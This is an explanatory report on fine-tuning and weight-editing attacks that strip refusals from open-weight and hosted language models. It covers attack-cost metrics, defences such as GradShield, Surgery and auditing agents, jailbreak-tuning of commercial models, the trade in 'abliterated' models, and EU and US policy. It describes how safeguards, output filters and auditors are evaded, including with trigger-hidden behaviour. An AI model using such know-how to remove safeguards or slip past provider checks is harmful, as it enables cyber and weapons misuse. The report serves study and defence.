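In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues count only the training steps after such a conversion, and note that a guarantee about compute would have to specify the conversion's resource requirements separately. These aren't always small. Undoing SpecDef, for instance, can make a model several times larger, and finding the right conversion can take more work than applying it. If two equivalent models remain far apart once finding and applying the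 conversion are counted, as Lee and colleagues' distilled and original models might, the difference is real and the metric should show it.

Attack costs also fall as methods improve. Volkov estimated that removing refusals went from taking hundreds of GPU-hours to taking minutes in two years, though part of that estimate is weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a new technique could reveal that a developer had released a model without sufficient safeguards. Testers can date their results and repeat the tests as new attacks appear, which works well for a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies, so it needs a safety margin at release. If costs halve every year and the protection has to last three years, the attack cost at release must be eight times the attacker's budget. Nobody knows the actual rate, and one new technique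 could eliminate the margin.

Nearly all current models also score alike. All 21 models in TamperBench ended above 0.74, and in *A Few Steps Further*, six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished between 0.515 and 0.527 at the highest learning rate, against 0.528 without a defence. This is partly because harm is reported at one large budget, by which time most defences have failed. Measuring how much training it takes to reach a fixed amount of harm separates the models better, as with the 66, 23 and 10 steps above, but those differences amount to very little computing. If every model's refusals can be removed in minutes, similar scores are correct, and a developer shouldn't use small differences between them to claim that its model is safe.

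The strongest objection is that a low attack cost matters little if the altered model can't do much harm. This counts against any version of the metric in which h measures only compliance. If h measures dangerous ability, as the post-attack score in the safety-gap work partly does, a weak model has a high attack cost because the attacker would have to teach it the missing skills. Testing such abilities is harder than counting refusals, and the result depends on the quality of the tests.

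### Which budget matters

Someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need to attack a released one, which sets a ceiling on what a defence can achieve. If a is the cost of the cheapest other way to get an equally dangerous model, the attacker pays

min(c(θ), a).

Suppose an attack costs $50 and the best alternative costs $2,000. A defence that makes the attack 100 times as expensive raises c(θ) to $5,000, but the attacker switches to the $2,000 alternative.

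Instead of removing a model's safeguards, an attacker can often get a comparable model with much less compute than training one from scratch would take. If another open-weight model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the attacker can use that. If the developer has also released the base model, which has never learned to refuse, the attacker can turn it into an assistant without any refusal training. *Token Buncher* estimates that this takes hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours, so making refusals take more GPU-hours than that to remove would achieve nothing. This limit doesn't apply to knowledge that the developer filtered out of pretraining, because the base model lacks it too.

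Current attacks use so little compute that a defence could greatly increase the amount they need and still leave it far below what training from scratch takes. If a defence made the earlier hypothetical attack on an 8B model take 1,000 times as much compute, the attack would go from two minutes to 33 hours on the same GPU, which is still less than 0.002 per cent of the pretraining compute. Casper and colleagues similarly note that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

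It therefore makes sense to report the reachable set at several budgets, each tied to a kind of attacker. A few hundred dollars covers a hobbyist with a rented GPU. Wallace and colleagues assumed a million-dollar budget, which covers a well-funded team of experts. For an open-weight model, the larger budget matters even if few people have it, because one capable attacker can publish the altered weights for others to use. The largest budgets would matter more if governments could detect and stop big training runs, because attackers would then find it harder to train their own model instead of altering a well-defended one.

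### A number or a curve

With several budgets, the natural result is a curve. Let H(B) be the highest harm score the attacker can reach with budget B while keeping enough utility:

H(B) = the largest h(θ′) for θ′ in R(θ, B) with u(θ′) ≥ ρ · u(θ).

The attack cost is the budget at which this curve first reaches φ, so the curve contains the single number and much more besides.

Reducing the cheaply reachable set to a single number can badly mislead. Ehghaghi and colleagues report the compute at which an attack first succeeds on half of all requests, and set it to infinity if the attack never reaches half. An early version of Tulu 3 therefore has an infinite score against the prompt-rewriting attack, although the attack succeeded on 42 per cent of requests. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer would care much more about the 42 per cent.

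*A Few Steps Further* draws such curves for fine-tuning. It saved 21 versions of each model during a 3,375-step attack and measured the harm and ability of each. A single run can give a misleading curve because its harm can fall with further training, while H(B) can never fall as the budget grows. For Qwen3-8B with the VAA defence, the harm score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would keep an earlier version if it was still capable enough. The early parts of these curves also overstate how many steps a short attack needs, because the learning rate was still rising to its full value.

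The same curves show why ability should be considered alongside harm. VAA kept a Zephyr model's harm score below 0.07 throughout, the best result in the study. But that model scored 0.425 on the ability tests before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version.

A sound report would contain:

- the model's harmfulness and dangerous abilities both before and after the attacks, in line with the case for testing with and without safeguards in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025)
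- the kinds of change the testers tried, including weight edits and rescaling, and the ones they left out
- costs in FLOP and money, with data and labour listed separately
- the harm threshold, the tests behind it, and results for more than one utility limit
- the number of trials, the range of settings, and the most harmful run as well as the average
- curves of harm and utility that continue well past the budget of the attacker in question
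- the same attacks on an undefended version and on open-weight models that people can already download
- the date, and a plan for repeating the tests when better attacks appear

Few developers do anything close to this, and for large models the search would be expensive. Hossain and colleagues used 6,720 fine-tuning runs in their main search, all on models with at most 8 billion weights, and ran far fewer trials on their two larger models. A developer could search for good settings on a smaller model from the same family and spend the remaining budget on the most promising ones, but would then have to check that the best settings for the small model also work well on the large one.

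## Does keeping the weights private solve the problem?

Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model's refusals any harder to train away, but it gives the provider several chances to stop an attack. Customers who can only send prompts have no ordinary way to change the weights. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change them by uploading sample requests and answers. The provider trains a copy of the model on these examples, often with LoRA, without handing over its weights.

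### Where the provider can act

Before training starts, the provider can screen the uploaded data. Microsoft, for example, rejects a training job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. During training, the provider controls the program and can limit how the examples change the model. After training, it can test the altered model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test in 13 categories, including violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

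Once the model is in use, the provider can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, and close a user's account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who bypass its safeguards may lose access, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking individual users after a clear violation.

### Attacks on commercial models

These checks have often failed. After Qi and colleagues' cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stanford's HAI institute argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

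In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The research came from FAR.AI, which later tested Inkling. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all harmful requests, and the highest StrongREJECT score was 6 per cent. Afterwards all three scored above 80 per cent, as did an open-weight model from DeepSeek, so keeping the weights private made little visible difference.

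FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, reports that models from all three companies complied fully with requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Newer models seemed more vulnerable. The paper concludes that companies and policymakers should treat releasing any model that people can fine-tune as releasing its "evil twin", equally capable but willing to help with anything.

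For a hosted model, that conclusion seems too strong. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks, though they knew of no reliable protection against more sophisticated ones. The providers could have added such a filter without making the refusals any more durable. However, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that defences which check training examples or outputs one at a time are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent such attacks.

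### Auditing the altered model

A provider can review a whole fine-tuning job instead of judging each example separately. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to an AI agent. The agent could read the training data, query the original and altered models, and run tests adapted to what it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

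The agent audited eight attacks that content filters had missed and five harmless jobs, 20 times each. With all its tools, it caught 56.2 per cent of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Testing with a standard set of harmful requests caught only 19.4 per cent at the same false alarm rate, because some altered models misbehave only when the user asks in a particular way that the attacker has taught them.

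Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate could be a problem for a large service. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 jobs are attacks. The agent would catch about six and also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. The rate is also uncertain, since it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of just five harmless models. But some of those models had accidentally become slightly less safe, so not every false alarm was a plain mistake.

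The 56.2 per cent is an average over the eight attacks. An attacker who knew which kind the agent tended to miss would succeed more often than average.

### What providers have changed

Since FAR.AI's tests, OpenAI has begun closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. In July, OpenAI stopped new jobs for customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so the closure doesn't remove any harmful ones that have already passed the checks.

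*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't present the shutdown as a safety measure. Sawers notes that Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini models, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude.

The models offered for fine-tuning tend to be old. OpenAI lists only three models for training on sample answers, all GPT-4.1 models from April 2025. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in mid-2026, and that model was already Anthropic's smallest when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service. The evidence for Google is weaker because it comes from a customer's forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning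 be available for Gemini 3.x models*, which says that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for fine-tuning in 2026 but that no Gemini 3 model was yet.

An attacker who gets past the checks therefore usually ends up with a model less capable than the company's best. This limits the harm, but it doesn't show that the checks have improved.

### Filtering examples by their effect

Some training examples weaken refusals although they contain nothing harmful, so a filter that reads only their content can miss them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, instead estimate what each example would do to the model. Their safety measure S is how strongly the model prefers to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help", over "Sure". The score for a training example x is, in simplified form,

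score(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S,

where L(x) is the training error on that example. Training moves the weights against ∇L(x), so a high score means that the example would make S fall.

In a model with two weights and ∇S = (2, −1), an example with the gradient (3, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a training step on it with a learning rate of 0.01 would lower S by about 0.05. An example with the gradient (1, 2) scores zero and would leave S about the same.

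The provider first trains on all the customer's data and tests the resulting model. It scores the examples only if the model fails, then removes the worst ones and trains again from the original model. The provider rejects a job that keeps failing. Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the training data, so it adds about 25 per cent to the time for a four-pass job, not counting the repeated training.

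Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded afterwards. The subtly harmful examples contain no openly harmful content.

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Subtly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 29 |
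| Llama Guard, a filter from Meta | 7 | 53 |
| Adding examples of safe answers | 93 | 8 |
| Safe LoRA, a repair after training | 99 | 62 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

GradShield was the only one of these that worked against both kinds of data, and the model still learned its harmless task about as well as without a defence. When half the examples were openly harmful, one round of filtering left an attack success rate of 26 per cent, and a second reduced it to 1 per cent. When 90 per cent were harmful, the rate was still 25 per cent after two rounds.

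The method relies on a safety test that can detect a compromised model. Ordinary tests tend to miss attacks that hide the harmful behaviour behind a code or a trigger, and Hu and colleagues exclude these attacks. A provider would need something like the auditing agent to detect them.

### Constraining the training

A provider can also train on all the data but restrict what the model learns from it, as AsFT and SafeHold do. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, do this through the model's attention heads, the parts that decide how strongly each token draws on the others. Many heads put a great deal of their attention on one token, usually the first, whatever it means. For each head h, the researchers compare how strongly it does this on harmful answers and on refusals:

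dₕ = (attention to that token on harmful answers) − (the same on refusals).

They found that more heads had a positive d after training on more harmful data. Surgery therefore adds a penalty to the usual training error,

L = L_task + λ × (the average of max(0, dₕ) over all heads),

which pushes heads with a positive d back towards zero and leaves the others alone.

In the main test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems from data that was between 0 and 20 per cent harmful. Surgery reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 23.1 to 8.4 per cent, while the best of six other defences reduced it to 13.9. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 68.7 per cent with Surgery and 65.6 without a defence. Training took 0.24 hours with Surgery instead of 0.19.

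At ten times the learning rate, 23.3 per cent of answers were unsafe with Surgery. But a provider can refuse to train at that rate, and few honest customers would want it to use that rate, since accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 6.2 per cent.

Surgery's results are more convincing than the explanation of why it works, because the paper contradicts itself on whether switching off the heads with a positive d makes a model more or less harmful.

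Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for refusing, which gave little protection in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, first rewrite each weight matrix W as

W̃ = WU,

where U is a rotation that they calculate from the model's activations on refusals. This concentrates much of what matters for refusing in fewer numbers, and the model still computes the same function because the rotation can be reversed. They then freeze the most important tenth of the numbers in W̃ and train the rest.

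After fine-tuning on an ordinary task, a Llama 2 model scored 53.8 on a measure of harm that averages plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing a tenth of the original weights lowered the score to 34.0, freezing half lowered it to 18.4, and freezing a tenth after the rotation lowered it to 14.7. Changing the parameterisation helped the defender here, but it helped the attacker in the rescaling experiments. Because the fine-tuning task was ordinary, the test is better evidence about accidental damage than about deliberate attacks.

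### Repairing the model afterwards

The provider can also let the training run normally and then correct the weights. Safe LoRA adjusts the finished LoRA update to fit better with the model's earlier safety training. RESTA adds a fixed change v, meant to restore safe behaviour, to the altered weights θ′. These repairs are convenient because the provider doesn't have to find the harmful examples or change the training program.

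The available results for Safe LoRA are poor. In the GradShield tests, it did nothing against openly harmful data. With subtly harmful data, it lowered the attack success rate from 75 to 62 per cent, but the results varied so much between five runs that the drop could be due to chance. The GradShield paper proposes a rival method and may not have used the best settings for Safe LoRA.

A provider that suspects an attack can delete the altered model and still have the original, so it doesn't need a repair to be safe. Repair is mainly useful for honest customers whose training has accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

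### What an attacker can reach

With hosted fine-tuning, the provider decides which changes to allow, so the reachable set R(θ, B) shrinks to

{ θ′ in R(θ, B) : the provider offers the change, and θ′ passes its checks }.

An attacker without access to the weights can't use directional ablation, pruning or rescaling unless the provider offers them, and can't run any training that the provider's program doesn't allow. The same model can therefore cost very little to attack when its weights are available and much more when it is offered only as a service.

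Failed attempts also cost more. Someone with a downloaded copy can run 40 trials and keep the worst result, whereas a hosted customer may lose the account after the first. Suppose that a training job costs $20, that opening a new account under a false identity costs $500, and that 44 per cent of attempts get past the auditor. If the attempts are independent and the attacker needs a new account for each, the expected cost of one success is

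(20 + 500) / 0.44 ≈ $1,180,

of which the training itself accounts for only about $45. Better identity checks would therefore raise the attack cost more than slower training would. If the attacker has found a kind of attack that the auditor nearly always misses, though, the cost falls to little more than $520.

The altered model also stays behind the provider's filters, so its harm score h should be based on the answers that reach the customer. A model that complies with every request would still score low if an outside filter blocked nearly all its harmful answers. Testing the model both with and without the filter would show how much the low score depends on it.

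The provider can withdraw a harmful model once it notices the misuse, but it can't take back answers the attacker has already received. The attacker may have used those answers to train an open model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. All these protections also depend on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who stole them could modify the model as freely as one they had downloaded.

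## What changes when anyone can download the weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls that a hosting provider has. Casper and colleagues write that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The public also gets a technology that it can inspect, adapt and run without a company's permission. People who agree about how easily safeguards can be removed still disagree about whether these benefits justify the loss of control.

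### What the developer gives up

A company that finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can replace the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the faulty one can keep using it, and an attacker will choose whichever version is easier to alter.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters that sit outside it. Nobody monitors how people use the model or notices a failed attempt to alter it, so an attacker can keep trying. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's closed models, where the company screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can cut off a user. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that overseeing open models depends on users being transparent about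 what they do, which malicious users won't be.

Researchers can see a little of this use from outside. In January 2026, Vicens reported for Reuters (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*) that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' security controls, hundreds of them with the guardrails removed. Criminals can easily take over such computers, so they may not need their own hardware. A model on a private machine would probably not appear in such a survey.

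### One person's edit serves everyone

The attack cost defined at the start is the cost to whoever alters the model. Everyone after that person only has to download the result. If making the altered model costs c, downloading it costs d, and N people use it, the average cost per user is

c/N + d.

Suppose a skilled team spends $100,000 breaking an unusually good safeguard, and 10,000 people download the resulting model. The team has spent $10 per downloader, but each downloader pays only for the download. If a stronger defence had raised the team's cost to $10 million and the team had still paid it, the downloaders would have paid no more.

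For an open-weight model, then, the relevant attacker is the most capable person willing to share, even if the typical user has no idea how to edit a model. There need not be many such people. If 2,000 people are able to break a safeguard and each has one chance in 500 of doing so and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent,

assuming that they decide independently. A higher attack cost still helps, because it reduces the number of people who can make the first edit and may delay them. It doesn't protect against each user separately, as a lock on each of 10,000 doors would.

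People who download a model still need a machine that can run it. This is a minor obstacle for a model with 8 billion weights, but a model as large as Inkling needs far more hardware than most people own. A company can remove this obstacle too by hosting an altered model for paying customers.

### The supply of stripped models

Most of the evidence about sharing comes from Hugging Face, a platform where people publish and download models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone had removed the model's safeguards. A year earlier, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) had found about 7,000 by searching for similar words.

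The two counts show that a user who wants a model without refusals can choose from thousands and needn't know how to make one. The difference between the counts isn't evidence of a decline, because they used different terms and possibly different methods. They also don't show how many distinct models there are, since people often upload the same altered model in several sizes or formats. A tag is only the uploader's description. One uploader tells users that an edited version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, a higher rate than Young found when testing published edits of other models.

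Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for any of these, and the platform hasn't made clear which of these models it prohibits. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available a month later, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

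People who work on these models disagree about how much the supply of stripped models matters. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't make anyone misuse it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thought offering stripped models to everybody was different. The arithmetic above supports Woodward on this point. Andrew Arditi, whose work on refusal directions underlies many of the edits, said he felt "a bit torn".

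Stripped models are now also sold commercially. On 31 August a startup named Abliteration began offering an edited version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that month. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company removed the refusals by orthogonalisation, the weight edit used in directional ablation, and says that the model kept its reasoning, coding and agent abilities. It markets the model for offensive hacking, testing other systems' defences and similar work that mainstream models refuse. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, confirms that the product is GLM-5.3 and presents it as a service for businesses. Customers can set their own rules for what the model may do, and by default the company retains none of their data.

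Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. An investor quoted in the same report feared a grey market in jailbroken models. The company says its model won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. As with any hosted model, the seller could add more limits, and a government could order it to stop offering the service. Neither is possible with a copy that people have already downloaded.

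### What openness offers

A 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, lists the main benefits of open weights. Open weights let more people take part in AI research, including people with few resources, and reduce a few large developers' control over the market. They also let users keep their data private, because a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from their lower prices (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

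For some supporters of open models, the strongest reason is political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argues that releasing models openly helps prevent a massive concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good. Thinking Machines similarly argues that every model reflects the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that outsiders can examine and revise them only if they have the weights.

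Safety research benefits from open weights as well. Much of what researchers know about why refusals are easy to remove comes from experiments on them. Fine-tuning also helps people build defences. The winners of a US government competition on automated security fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight models into classifiers that check text against a written policy.

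Thinking Machines estimates that fine-tuning through a provider captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't address the concern about concentrated power, because the provider still decides who may use the model and for what.

### Whom would a restriction stop?

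Opponents of restrictions on open weights argue that they wouldn't stop the people they are meant to stop. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who writes that people share published weights worldwide within minutes. A US ban would block legitimate American companies and researchers from using the weights, while criminals abroad would still download them. A similar argument applies to safety requirements. If an attacker can strip a model's refusals in minutes, requiring the developer to train them in would mainly inconvenience honest users.

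MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects both arguments. People can break many laws, including those on guns and copyright, but governments still find them useful. Most people who want an open model get it from a platform such as Hugging Face and run a large one on computers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban could reach all of those companies and would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary users would find it harder to get and less attractive. MacCarthy sees the real gap in countries beyond the reach of US law, and proposes cooperating with China to close it.

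The comparison with guns is weaker than MacCarthy suggests, because a government can confiscate a gun but not every copy of a file. A ban would work best on casual users, who depend on convenient platforms, and worst on a well-organised criminal group or a foreign state with its own servers. Making the model inconvenient to obtain would therefore prevent some attacks if a lone amateur could do serious harm with it, but few if only an expert team could.

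A rule that applies before release can keep the weights off the internet, but after release it can only limit how far they spread. Peng's objection is strong against banning a model that people have already downloaded. It is weak against restricting a domestic developer that has not yet published anything, unless a foreign developer releases an equivalent model.

### Compared with what is already available

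A developer can also defend a release on the ground that people could get the same help elsewhere. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term includes everything people can already use, such as other open models, closed models, search engines and textbooks. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines about Inkling. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model that adds nothing to anyone's ability to do harm would lose its benefits without preventing any harm.

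The evidence on marginal risk differs between kinds of harm. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University thought marginal risk had been established for some generated images, many of which came from open models such as Stable Diffusion. He considered it less clear for scams that use cloned voices, because society's existing defences against fraud might also work against them. Casper has since described open models as the preferred tool for making sexual abuse images of children, because they run offline on the user's device, where there is little opportunity to moderate them.

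The comparison has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. As Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes about gpt-oss, OpenAI measured the model against a moving target, using its own internal framework and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it is at most 5 per cent more dangerous than the best one already available. After ten such releases the most dangerous open model is

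1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as dangerous as the original baseline, and after twenty it is about 2.65 times as dangerous, although no developer ever took a step that looked significant. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as a current one would reveal this drift.

A model can also add risk without being more capable than its rivals, for example by running on cheaper hardware and so reaching more people. Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't extend the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, its handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use.

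The baseline should also reflect what an attacker can actually get. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with the company's own models. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, but never got past those of the protected Claude models. GLM-5.3 therefore added a lot for an attacker who can't use Claude for hacking, even though its abilities were not new.

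Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains commercially if people distrust open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and has bought Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models. But Fasano and colleagues cite separate support for the capability finding, a CAISI assessment from September that also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

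So far there is little sign of the damage Anthropic feared. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. Misuse on private machines is also unmonitored, which makes it hard to count as well as to stop, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

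### Holding back and releasing in stages

The marginal-risk argument doesn't apply to the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because no comparable open model is available yet. The case for holding a model back is strongest at that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours such caution, and in April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models.

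Waiting to publish a model's weights is more valuable because the developer can't take them back after release. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit a year and has a one-in-ten chance of causing 200 units of lasting harm. If three months of controlled access would reveal whether the danger is real, waiting gives up 2.5 units of benefit. In return, it avoids 20 units of harm on average, minus the benefits lost if the developer cancels the release.

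That result assumes that controlled access will reveal the danger and that nobody else will release an equivalent model in the meantime. Both assumptions are easy to get wrong, and recent experience casts doubt on the second. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model only four months behind a closed one at hacking, and GLM-5.3 then nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months of its announcement.

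A delay of a few months still has some value. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before the same abilities spread without the same safeguards. How much the delay helps depends on the danger. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of hearing about it, though defenders who found 10,000 flaws would still have much work to do to get the repairs installed. Preparing for a new disease takes far longer, so a few months' warning would help much less with biological weapons.

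Staged release is meant to use this time while keeping the benefits of openness. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that might begin with a limited group using the model through a monitored service, followed by general access. The developer might then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model and vetted safety researchers study the weights directly. Publishing the weights would come last, if at all. At each step the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky to release now might become safe to release as defences improve.

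Z.ai used a short staged release for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws and first gave it only to selected security partners. It published the weights after two weeks of testing with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws, but hardly long enough for the owners of millions of computers to install fixes. The delay also didn't make the model's refusals any harder to remove once the weights were public.

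Thinking Machines acknowledges a conflict in this approach. Defenders learn by working with capable models, but widening access to teach them also widens the group that could misuse the model. The company hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should halt the process. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for a path between open and closed release, and pairs openness with public investment in resilience. It warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse.

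### What European law requires of people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, whether or not the weights are open. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

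Someone who modifies another company's model could in principle become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the 8B model in the earlier compute example, a third of the pretraining compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 million times as much as the hypothetical attack on its refusals would use. Directional ablation would use even less than that attack.

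The Commission designed the threshold to decide when a modified model is different enough from the original to need its own provider. Many businesses fine-tune models for customer service, translation or other narrow tasks, and requiring each to take on a model developer's paperwork would be pointless. Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties cover only the modification. The amount of computing used is a reasonable but crude indicator of how much new ability someone has added, but a very poor indicator of lost safeguards, because removing refusals adds almost no ability and exposes what the model could already do.

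For stripped models, the more relevant European rules apply to the original developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help providers show they comply with the Act, has a chapter on models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it commit to safeguards that are robust enough, given how they release the model, to withstand adversarial pressure, and the code explicitly gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on refusals that only work on its own servers. The code sets no minimum number of steps, dollars or FLOP that a safeguard must withstand, so what counts as robust enough is a matter of judgement.

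### American law and federal policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers answer for altered copies of their models, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. That compute threshold is 30 per cent of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the European threshold of one third.

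Below that threshold, the bill treated the altered model as a derivative of the original. Before release, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. When testing the model, the developer would also have had to consider what people might do to it after training. The developer would have had to be able to shut down completely only the copies it controlled.

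Opponents argued that the bill would discourage open release, since no developer can control what strangers do with its weights. Today's defences withstand so little fine-tuning or editing that a developer could hardly have complied by making refusals more durable. It would have had to show that the model wasn't capable enough to cause such harm even with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI later tried to do for gpt-oss. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

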